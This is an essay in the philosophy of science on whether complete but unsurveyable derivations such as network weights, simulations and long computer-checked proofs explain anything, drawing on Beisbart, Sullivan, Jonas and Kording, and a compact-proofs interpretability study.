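Páez is more convincing about what we would learn from the weights if we could see them. The effect of one input often depends on the others. In the fire alarm, when the second reading is 7, raising the first from 3 to 4 changes nothing, but raising it from 8 to 9 raises the output by 1. In a network with millions of weights, such dependencies make it very hard to see how any one input affects the output. They are a reason to doubt that the list of weights will help anyone understand the network, which Erasmus and colleagues already accept, but they don't cast doubt on whether the list is true.

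**Is the causal talk only an analogy?** Salmon's causal processes are physical, like a car that carries a scratch. Páez points out that a network's "neurons" pass on numbers, and concludes that Erasmus and colleagues are only drawing an analogy when they speak of signals and causal interactions. The computer's circuits contain real causes, but he thinks we couldn't match them to the operations in the hidden layers.

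This underestimates what programmers can do. They can find where the computer's memory holds an activation, overwrite the number and see how the output changes. That is an intervention in Woodward's sense, on a physical object. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, also defends mechanistic explanations of networks, arguing that they can uncover elements that traditional techniques may overlook.

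### Networks as mathematics

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, agrees with Páez that, strictly speaking, a network contains no causes, but argues that we can still explain it. Networks are software, and the same software can run on many machines. If a faulty chip produces a wrong answer, the fault is in that machine, not the network. Buijsman therefore treats a network as an abstract mathematical object and adapts Woodward's account of explanation to it. To explain an output, we show how it would have differed if the input or the weights had been different. We can also ask how the whole network depends on its training. For example, some face-recognition systems were much less accurate for people with dark skin because the training data contained few of their faces, and adding more reduced the gap.

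Dependence in mathematics often runs both ways, as it does between the flagpole and its shadow. Programs can calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a different output, so we can reason from outputs to inputs as well as from inputs to outputs. Why, then, does the input explain the output and not the reverse? Buijsman answers that any machine running the network has to process the input before it produces the output. Changing the input can change the output, but overwriting the output doesn't change the input.

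This is a good answer, but it relies on the physical machine for the direction of explanation. If a patient asks why the hospital's computer classed her scan as "dense", a causal explanation would already have been fine. The mathematical view is more helpful for questions that aren't about a particular run.

Buijsman gives the example of a theorem about fairness by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. Suppose that 20% of women and 10% of men carry a disease, and a test estimates each person's risk. We would like the average estimate for each sex to match its true rate. We would also like carriers to get the same average estimate, a, whether they are women or men, and non-carriers to get the same average estimate, b. Then:

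- For women, 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.2.
- For men, 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a − b = 1. Since both are probabilities, a must be 1 and b must be 0, so only a perfect test can meet all these demands. This short derivation explains why every version of a network fails at least one of them, without mentioning the weights. An engineer with a complete list of the weights could confirm each failure, but would not see from the list that it was unavoidable.

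### What the word "explanation" settles

Much of this dispute is verbal, and no experiment on the network could decide between the positions. All sides could agree that the 11 million weights entail the output and that no radiologist can follow the deduction. Erasmus and colleagues call the deduction an explanation that people don't understand. By Ratti and López-Rubio's standard, it is too complex to explain anything. Páez would rather drop the word "explanation" and speak of "understandable AI", and grants that it is "largely irrelevant" whether we call the various routes to understanding "explanations".

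The choice of word matters once someone has promised an explanation. Under Erasmus and colleagues' definition of "explanation", a hospital that promises to explain its system's decisions can keep its promise by giving each patient a file of 11 million numbers. Erasmus and colleagues wouldn't recommend this, since they want developers to turn explanations into ones the particular user can understand. But then patients need an interpretation, which the indefeasibility thesis doesn't guarantee.

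Different people also need to know different things about a system. A patient may want to know which part of the scan led to the output "dense", and how often the system is wrong about women like her. An engineer looking for a fault may need the weights, because a simplified version might leave the fault out. A regulator has to judge how the system treats everyone, which even a thousand explanations of single cases may not reveal. A regulator without access to the model also has to take the developer's word for what is inside it, which is the position Páez describes.

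Erasmus and colleagues worry that if every explanation has to satisfy doctors, patients and the general public at once, developers will have to build simple systems that may be less accurate. That would be a serious loss if a more complex system would have found more cancers. But simple systems aren't always less accurate. Páez describes short lists of if-then rules for predicting strokes, which doctors can use as easily as ordinary medical scoring systems. On the same data, these lists did about as well as one standard machine-learning method and not much worse than two others.

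## Does simulating a system in full detail explain it?

A trace records a single run, but anyone who has a network's weights can change the input or one of the weights and run the network again. Scientists do the same with models of pendulums, storms and galaxies. By Beisbart's definition, a computer simulation follows how a real or imagined system changes over time by solving a model's equations, at least approximately. Unlike a trace, a simulation can be rerun to find out what would have happened in other circumstances. Simulations are therefore a harder challenge than traces for anyone who doubts that deduction is enough for explanation.

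### Simulations as arguments

Beisbart (2012) argues in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?* that scientists can learn something new about the world from a computer, without observing the world, because a simulation is an argument. They start from what they already know or assume, and the result follows from it. He claims that we can rewrite any simulation as an argument that justifies its result equally well, and that running the program carries out this argument.

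His example is a piece of gum that hangs from the ceiling by a thread. Somebody keeps pushing it, and friction slows it down. Let φ be the angle between the thread and the vertical, and v the rate at which this angle changes. Then v itself changes at the following rate:

acceleration = −(g/l) sin φ − (γ/m) v + (f₀/ml) cos(ωt)

The first term is the effect of gravity on a pendulum of length l, the second is friction, and the third is a push with a regular rhythm. For some values of these quantities the motion is chaotic, and there is no formula that gives the angle at any later time. So the computer moves forward in short steps of length Δt, using two rules:

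- new angle = old angle + Δt × old v
- new v = old v + Δt × acceleration

As an example, we can leave out the friction and the pushes and make the thread about a metre long, so that g/l is 10. We let go of the gum at an angle of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) and use steps of 0.1 seconds. The initial acceleration is −10 × sin 0.2, or about −1.99. After one step the angle is still 0.2, because v was 0, but v is now −0.199. After two steps the angle is 0.180, and after three it is 0.140.

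This run can be written as an argument whose premises are the starting angle, the starting v and the two rules. The conclusion, the list of later angles, follows by arithmetic. Since the acceleration comes from Newton's laws, the argument seems to be just what the deductive-nomological (DN) account requires.

It needs some repairs, though. The rules are only approximately true of real gum, which would have swung back to about 0.190 after the first step instead of staying at 0.2. Shorter steps make this error smaller. Computers also round numbers, so one that adds 10¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰ may return 10¹⁰. The numbers on the screen therefore don't exactly match the ones that follow from the premises. We could replace the premises with a description of how the machine really adds, but scientists rarely know such details. Beisbart prefers to weaken the conclusion to say only that the angles are *approximately*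 the numbers on the screen. The premises support this as long as the errors stay small, which we can't take for granted when the motion is chaotic.

With these repairs, a weather simulation deduces tomorrow's storm from today's measurements and the laws of fluid motion. On the DN account, this deduction explains the storm, even if it has more steps than anyone could read in a lifetime.

### The feeling of having seen it happen

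*Simulation and the Sense of Understanding* (Kuorikoski 2009) warns that people often confuse the sense of understanding with understanding itself when they judge how much understanding a simulation provides.

A simulation could easily produce this feeling. Cosmologists simulate how matter in the universe gathered into large structures, using artificial particles to represent the matter. Someone who watches the particles drift together into these structures on a screen may feel that there is nothing left to explain. But a viewer who has no idea what would have happened if the particles had been spread more evenly at the start, or if gravity weakened faster with distance, may understand very little about the outcome, despite having seen a vivid description of it. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists, too, sometimes overestimate how detailed, coherent and deep their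 understanding is.

Kuorikoski wants to replace appeals to the feeling of understanding with explicit criteria of explanatory relevance. He also thinks we need to reconsider what a single human mind contributes to scientists' collective understanding. According to Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Kuorikoski considers two ways people might draw the inferences that understanding requires. They might have a simpler model of what the simulation does, or they might let the computer draw the inferences for them.

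Beisbart raises a doubt about the second option when the computer runs a neural network. Strictly speaking, the person and the computer then understand the phenomenon together, and the question was whether the person understands it. The same doubt applies to the cosmologist's viewer, who can answer any question about the particles by starting another run. In this respect, the viewer may be no better off than someone who consults de Regt and Dieks's oracle.

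### Behaviour with no short cut

Sometimes there may be nothing better than a simulation. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* contrasts two ways of deriving what a system will do from facts about its parts. A short-cut derivation uses something like a formula that gives the system's state at any later time. A simulation is a "long-winded" derivation because it has to go through every step the system goes through.

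Bedau illustrates his view with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The best known is John Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell is either alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A row of three live cells turns into a column of three and then back into a row, so we know it will be a row after a million steps, because a million is even. But the R-pentomino, a pattern of just five live cells, grows and shifts for 1,103 steps before it settles down, a number people discovered by running the pattern.

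Bedau calls a large-scale property of a system *weakly emergent* if we can derive it from the facts about the parts, but only by simulation. The parts and their rules fully determine such a property. In *strong* emergence, a whole would have causal powers that its parts could not account for, and Bedau sees no evidence that this plays any role in science.

Bedau writes that when a property is weakly emergent, the system's global behaviour has no simple explanation, which leaves room for a complicated one. *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* describes weak emergence as the view that small-scale properties explain large-scale ones, "but only in an especially complicated way". A supporter of the DN account can easily accept this. On an epistemic account, the 1,103 steps are a fact that perhaps nobody, however clever, can understand, because there is no shorter route to grasp.

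*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's 2013 objection that the definition of weak emergence concerns our knowledge and not the world, since it depends on what we can derive. This is only partly right, because whether a short cut exists is a question of mathematics, even though whether anyone has found it depends on people.

Even if some properties of a large neural network are weakly emergent, others may have short explanations. The R-pentomino has both kinds of property. When it settles down, it leaves behind several patterns, including two-by-two blocks of live cells. Each cell in such a block has three live neighbours, so it survives, and no dead cell next to the block has more than two, so none comes to life. This short explanation of why the blocks never change is complete, even though we may have to run all 1,103 steps to learn where they end up.

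### What reruns can explain

Durán (2017), in *Varying the explanatory span*, defends the explanatory power of simulations. He argues against the philosophers Weirich and Krohs, who hold that the mathematical model behind a simulation provides the explanation and the computer only does the calculations. Durán points out that programmers change the mathematical model a great deal before they can run it, and that some of these changes matter to the explanation.

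Durán discusses a satellite in an oval orbit around a planet. The planet's gravity stretches the satellite by varying amounts, which turns some of its mechanical energy into heat. The mathematical model treats the satellite as a point, which can't stretch, while the simulation model treats it as three masses joined by springs. The simulation's output shows regular spikes and a slow trend towards a circular orbit. According to Durán, the length of the spikes depends partly on the length of the springs, so we need the simulation model to explain that length. He attributes the slow trend to a rounding error, and says that anyone who took the whole output to represent the world would be explaining something that real satellites don't do. He concludes that a simulation model first explains the simulation's results, and explains the world only where those results represent it.

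The distinction is sound, but the slow trend is a doubtful example of an error. In Durán's own equations, the satellite's energy is −GMm/2a, where a is half the length of the orbit, so a shrinks as the satellite loses energy. Its angular momentum stays the same, so a(1 − e²) does too, where e measures how far the orbit is from a circle. As a shrinks, e must therefore fall, which means a real satellite's orbit should also become rounder. Rounding errors may have added to the trend, but we can't tell this from the output.

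We could learn more by rerunning the simulation without the term that turns motion into heat and seeing how much of the trend remains. Whatever remains can't be due to the heat. We could also shorten the springs and check that the spikes change. These are interventions in Woodward's sense, and nobody could carry them out on a real moon. The most useful result would be a general statement, such as "losing heat makes the orbit rounder", that we can apply to other satellites without simulating them. The simulation supplies the evidence for this statement, but somebody has to choose the right reruns and compare them.

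Durán relies on Kitcher's account of argument patterns and adds that simulations also bring practical gains. A simulation model fits Kitcher's account quite well because researchers can use the same code for many satellites. But the account doesn't require anyone to notice what the results have in common.

### Three video games on a simulated chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much complete data and a perfect simulation help us understand a system. Many neuroscientists believed they mainly lacked data about the brain, so Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a system about which they could get all the data they wanted. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console.

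Another team had already removed the chip's casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. It is accurate enough to run the original games.

Engineers also know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adding circuit is made of simpler circuits called logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording could therefore compare what each method found with the right answer, which nobody can do for the brain.

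The "behaviours" were three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, each simulated for ten seconds. Nobody played them, because the simulator was too slow and the joystick hardware was missing.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent for every transistor. They disabled it by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two games and 186 for only one. (These published figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

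The chip's transistors are parts of circuits for simple jobs such as adding, so it would be misleading to call one that only *Donkey Kong* needs a "Donkey Kong transistor". Suppose a certain transistor matters only when a sum carries a 1 into the last column, and only *Donkey Kong* happens to need such a sum before its first picture. Disabling the transistor would then stop that game but not the other two. If a fourth game were tested, it might need such a sum and stop too.

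Jonas and Kording tried six other kinds of analysis:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing a transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The five examples have no direct connection with the pixel's brightness |
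| Looking for coordinated switching among 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs, but strong coordination overall, as in brains | The interactions behind this are very simple |
| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms that look like brain signals | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether past activity in one region helps to predict another | In *Pitfall*, no influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the registers | The accumulator does influence the registers |
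| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Some of these findings are true, and the prediction test also identified some influences correctly. But nobody could have worked out from these results that the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions.

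The results for single transistors are a problem for a simple version of the what-if account. Jonas and Kording simulated removing each of 3,510 transistors in each of three games, which gave them 10,530 correct answers about what would happen. They still didn't learn what the transistors were for. The answers covered only whether a game would start, and were no basis for predicting what would happen in other games. An engineer who knows that a transistor belongs to the adding circuit can predict what will go wrong in any program that adds. What-if questions therefore have to be about the right things, in this case sums and instructions, and the simulation didn't show what those things were.

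They suggest controlling exactly which code the chip runs at a given moment, so that it does only one kind of operation. They also suggest starting from a theory. If they had known that processors contain adding circuits, for example, they could have looked for one.

### Is a chip enough like a brain?

Jonas and Kording themselves list many differences between the brain and the chip. Neurons are partly random, slow and far more varied than transistors, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs. A small team designed the chip in a few years, whereas brains evolved. When part of a brain is damaged, other parts can sometimes take over its work, but a chip can't reorganise itself like this.

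They reply that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has far fewer parts, it always does the same thing in the same circumstances, and they could measure and change anything in it. They see little reason to expect methods that fail on the chip to work on a brain.

This reply is strong but not conclusive, because a method can depend on a feature that brains have and chips lack. For example, if neighbouring neurons tend to do similar work, averaging over a region of the brain may be informative even if averaging over a region of a chip is not. Jonas and Kording accept that studying how individual parts respond is arguably more justified for brains, because brain areas are more strongly modular, but they add that this may be an illusion.

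The choice of behaviours also made the test harder. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that engage only one kind of processing, but a game uses much of the chip at once as it starts up. Jonas and Kording answer that even simple animal tasks involve attention, several senses and much else. They also call their use of the methods "naïve", so a more skilful analysis of the same data might have found more.

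None of this shows that enough data will produce understanding by itself. The simulation was complete and perfectly accurate, but engineers, who do understand the same chip, also have a description of it in terms of instructions, registers and sums.

### Learning from a model that is itself opaque

The simulated chip was a model of something engineers already understood. Scientists also use neural networks to study things nobody understands well, such as why some people develop schizophrenia. Can an opaque network help them understand the illness better?

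Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that our understanding is limited less by a model's opacity than by "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about.

She starts with a model that is easy to follow. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether neighbourhoods could become segregated without racist institutions. He put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays where it is if at least three are of its own kind. Even so, the board becomes segregated after enough moves.

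The model shows how segregation *could* arise from mild preferences, but not that real cities became segregated this way. For that, we need evidence that such preferences influence where people live, some of which social scientists found only years later. Knowing the model in more detail wouldn't have helped. It makes no difference whether someone runs it with coins or on a computer, or in which programming language. Similarly, a climate scientist whose program calculates factorials doesn't need to know which standard method it uses.

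Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- **Deep Patient** predicts illnesses from medical records. Its developers trained it on about 700,000 patients and tested it on 76,214 others for 78 conditions. It was more accurate than competing models, but one of its developers admitted that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests and not only on signs of disease.
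- **A network for skin cancer** classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with melanoma, so there is much less uncertainty about the link. The developers trained it mainly on white skin, and it is unreliable for other skin tones.
- **A network for sexual orientation** looked at photographs from dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women at telling which of two people was gay. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the network also picked up on grooming and on the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones.

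Of the three networks Sullivan compares, she thinks the one for skin cancer can give us the most understanding of its subject and the one for sexual orientation the least. Since all three are equally opaque, the difference must come from the evidence linking each network to its subject.

The comparison shows that this evidence matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't, because opacity is the same in all three cases. Testing that would require comparing networks that differ in opacity but have equally good evidence behind them. Sullivan's argument on this point rests on the coins and the factorials, where we know what each step does and lack only the details of how it does it. With Deep Patient, we don't know what the main steps are. Sullivan agrees that we couldn't learn anything from a model if we knew only its inputs and outputs, but she thinks developers can avoid this problem because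 they know enough about how they trained a network and can find out enough about what it responds to.

### Does the network contain an explanation?

Beisbart reports his and Räz's objection that Sullivan doesn't consider explanations of why things *actually* happen. The objection is a little unfair, since she discusses such explanations and says Deep Patient can't provide them until there is better evidence for the link. But they are right that her examples don't include a network that explains a particular patient's illness.

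In his 2025 paper, Beisbart asks what a scientist understands after training a network and using it to make a prediction. One of his examples is a set of networks that forecast the weather over the whole globe. Their developers used almost no knowledge of meteorology, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Later networks have done better than conventional models. As with a simulation, we can write a forecast as an argument:

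1. At an earlier time, the temperature, air pressure and so on had these values.
2. Later values depend on earlier ones in the way that the network's function specifies.
3. So the later values will be these.

The argument is valid, and if the network has a good record, we have reason to believe the second premise. But this premise isn't a recognised law, and it doesn't mention causes or a mechanism. The premises of a conventional weather simulation include the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and which scientists also use for many other systems. The network's weights may contain something equivalent, but the scientist doesn't know whether they do, and so can't accept the explanation for good reasons or reason with it.

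According to Beisbart, we lack a description of what the network does in terms of air, heat and pressure. Better evidence for the link wouldn't solve this problem, because we could be certain that the network will always predict storms correctly and still have no explanation of any storm. The number of steps isn't the main difficulty either. A weather simulation is opaque in Humphreys's sense, because nobody can check all its calculations, but we know which laws went into it.

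Researchers have sometimes found such a description. One group trained a network on planetary orbits and showed that it had recovered Newton's law of gravitation. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the group had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had built in Newton's second and third laws.

He accepts that scientists can learn about causes by running an opaque model with different inputs. In a study by Knüsel and Baumberger, a machine-learning model of the climate reproduced the observed rise in temperature when it included human influences, but not without them. This supports the claim that human activity is a cause of global warming. The method works only if the model tracks the real connection and the input that researchers change isn't standing in for some other cause that the model omits. Even then, they learn that something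 is a cause, but not how it has its effect.

Scientists could also build a second model that makes the same predictions as the network but uses variables they understand, as Boge describes in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*. The second model then provides the explanation, while the network shows that there is something to find. Physicists have begun to do this, though mostly with data they already understood well.

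Beisbart's argument also shows that evidence for the link is hard to gather until some of a model's opacity is removed. Schelling's model specifies a possible cause, people's preferences about their neighbours, so social scientists knew what to look for in real cities. Doctors can't test whether Deep Patient has identified the causes of an illness until they know, at least roughly, which features of the medical records it relies on and how it combines them.

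## Do shorter proofs show more understanding?

Hempel compared explanation with mathematical proof, but some correct proofs are too long for anyone to read. Looking for shorter proofs has partly worked for neural networks. Researchers who know how a small network computes its outputs can prove how accurate it is in far fewer steps than someone who doesn't. But a person can also be given a very short proof and learn only that its conclusion is true.

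### Correct but too long to read

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. Their plan is easy to follow. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible. Appel and Haken drew up a list of arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They also showed, for each arrangement, that if a map containing it needs five colours, then so does some smaller map. This contradicts the choice of a smallest map, so no map needs five colours. But the list has well over a thousand arrangements, and checking them took more calculation than anyone could do by hand.

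In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem was a proof in the traditional sense. He thought a proof had to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and see that it is right. Nobody could survey this one, so people who accepted the theorem were relying partly on a kind of experiment run by a computer. Paul Teller replied that surveyability affects whether we can tell that something is a proof, not whether it is one. Hempel likewise distinguished whether something is an explanation from whether its audience understands it.

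Mathematicians have since removed most of the doubt about the machine. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice this takes special software. The four-colour theorem now has a formal proof, and Hales, who cares most about the consistency and reliability of mathematics, sees that as a large gain. But the mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about its correctness.

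### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Mathematicians faced a far more extreme case in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs for which it equals 0), apart from one well-understood family, lie on a single vertical line. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives its size as 175,187 files and about 17 million lines.

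A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted it. None of these checks required anyone to know how the proof works. The communities look forward to work that will "help explain the new ideas". In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

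On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. This reduction after five days doesn't show a proportional gain in understanding, because the first version was never meant to be economical. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's guess about his argument: "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Removing unnecessary steps makes a proof shorter even if the remaining ones are as baffling as before. To help readers, Sernau's group also posted a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, roughly four times the length of the compact one.

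Mathematicians do already understand part of it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) summarises the argument in three sentences, which come to roughly this:

1. A certain sum over the prime numbers stays below a limit throughout some very long stretches.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, the sum would have to break that limit, so there is no such zero.
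3. The function has a symmetry that pairs zeros on the left with zeros on the right, so there are none on the left either.

The second and third steps use methods that number theorists know well. The first is difficult and relies on long chains of "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetrical function into another.

The accounts written for human readers are short because they leave out this first step. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with three AI systems, reduces the limit to thirteen hypotheses and doesn't prove any of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation from an estimate of this kind and notes that the paper does not derive the arithmetic part of the estimate. In early December, then, mathematicians could see why the Riemann hypothesis follows from the limit, but they still depended on the Lean check for the limit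 itself.

Mathematicians seem to have wanted more than a check that the proof was correct. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them filling a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear about a result they had known to be correct for ten days. According to McBurnett, Terence Tao had argued that summer that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first and more on giving a result its "right proof rather than its first proof". Finding the right proof may take a while. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio sees most of the last fifty years of number theory in the argument, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years.

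De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out that for most of history nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. A proof also gave readers a reason to believe the theorem without trusting anyone. Their title goes too far, since mathematicians now know that the hypothesis and everything they had derived from it are true, and they have a text they can search for ideas. But certifying a proof doesn't supply the understanding Thurston said people wanted.

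### Five pages about an operator

On December 2, Anthropic posted a much shorter proof, which settled the invariant subspace problem. In ordinary space, a rotation about an axis leaves the axis where it is. The problem concerns operators on a Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions. An operator here is a rule that moves every point of the space, subject to some conditions, and the question was whether every operator must map some smaller part of the space, such as a line or a plane, into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) contrasts the paper's five pages with a century of research on the problem.

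An expert can go through this five-page proof line by line, so it is surveyable in Tymoczko's sense. But page counts are a poor guide to how much there is to understand. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) found that the Lean version depends on 55,855 definitions, theorems and other items, including those from Lean's standard library. The paper is short partly because its readers already know much of this. The problems also differ, since someone looking for a counterexample can choose an operator that is easy to analyse, while someone working on the zeta function has to analyse that particular function.

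What a reader learns from a proof also depends on what they already know. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated solutions to open problems, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses. One of them, Roman Sauer, had a favourite trick of replacing a curved space with a certain object from another branch of mathematics. He recognised it in the solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", and so learned that it applied more widely than he had seen. Someone who had never used the trick could have checked every line of both solutions without noticing what they had in common.

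### Understanding as compression

Daniel Wilkenfeld gives a philosophical reason to expect length to matter. In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), he argues, roughly, that one person understands something better than another if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. For example, the fire alarm returns the higher of two temperature readings. If each reading is a whole number from 0 to 63, a table of its outputs has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. Someone who knows the rule "return the larger number" can produce any entry from those four words, while someone who has memorised the table needs thousands of facts to do the same.

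The obvious difficulty is that a zip file is shorter than the original but no clearer. A compression program can shrink the alarm's table by replacing repeated stretches with references to earlier ones, but nobody could look at the result and say what the alarm returns for 8 and 7. Wilkenfeld can answer that a person also needs a way to get useful information out of the representation. Someone who has only the zip file must use a computer to unpack it, which just gives them the table again. This answer is reasonable, but it means that the ability to use a description matters at least as much as its length.

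Two equally short proofs can also differ in what they convey. The sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2. We can prove this by induction. The formula is right for n = 1, and if it is right for some n, adding n + 1 gives (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which is the formula for the next number. Or we can write the numbers from 1 to n in a row and the same numbers backwards underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together make n(n + 1), and one row makes half of that. Most people find that only the second proof shows where the formula comes from, and the philosopher Marc Lange has argued that proofs by induction generally don't explain what they prove.

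### Proving how accurate a network is

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the connection between proof length and understanding by asking whether explaining how a neural network works makes it possible to prove its accuracy in fewer steps. Their explanations came from mechanistic interpretability, research that finds the internal variables and computations that cause a network's outputs.

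They trained 151 small networks, each from different random starting weights, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were one-layer transformers, which are simpler versions of the networks behind chatbots. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a human-readable theorem that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this type. The second is the record of that calculation on one network's weights. The record is much longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetical operations in the calculation. They judged its strength by how close the guaranteed accuracy came to the real one, so a proof that the accuracy is at least 0 needs no calculation but is worthless.

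Brute force, at the other extreme, runs the network on every input. The trace of one run is a proof about one input, so this amounts to joining 16.8 million such proofs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no knowledge of how the network works. The table compares brute force with three of the other proofs. Its figures are averages over the 151 networks, with operations and dimensions rounded to powers of 2.

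| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.70 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention | 2²² (4 million) | 0.68 | 2¹² |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy. It is called cubic because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which is 64 here. The advantage increases with longer inputs. For networks that return the largest of twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy.

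### What the researchers had to know

To find the shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks operate. A network gives each of the four numbers a weight, called attention, and then mostly copies the number with the most. Attention grows very quickly with the size of the number, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much as 40, and 10 gets almost none. The order of the numbers has little effect, as does a direct path from the last number to the output.

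The cubic proof uses only part of this. Suppose the input is 5, 20, 60, 31. The largest number is 60 and the last is 31. The other two affect the output through a kind of weighted average, so a mixture of 5 and 20 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would do alone. If the network gets all the simpler inputs right, such as 5, 5, 60, 31 and 20, 20, 60, 31, it must get the original right too. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different values, and there are far fewer of these than inputs with four. It saves more work by assuming the least favourable order for each set of numbers.

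To make the proof sub-cubic, the researchers also had to use the fact that attention depends on the size of a number and hardly at all on the last number in the input. They could then group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case in that group. But assuming the worst about each part of the network separately may allow for a combination that no input produces. Knowing which parts vary with which numbers helped them rule out some of these combinations. Without that step, the sub-cubic proof's guarantee falls from 0.70 to 0.35.

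The "unexplained dimensions" in the table are the number of values that someone would still have to find by inspecting the network, if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. Brute force makes no such assumptions, so every score has to be found. The network scores each of the 64 possible answers for each of 64⁴ inputs, which makes 64⁵ or 2³⁰ values. Once we know that the network consists of separate parts for attention, copying and the direct path, a few tables are enough, most of them with 64 × 64 entries.

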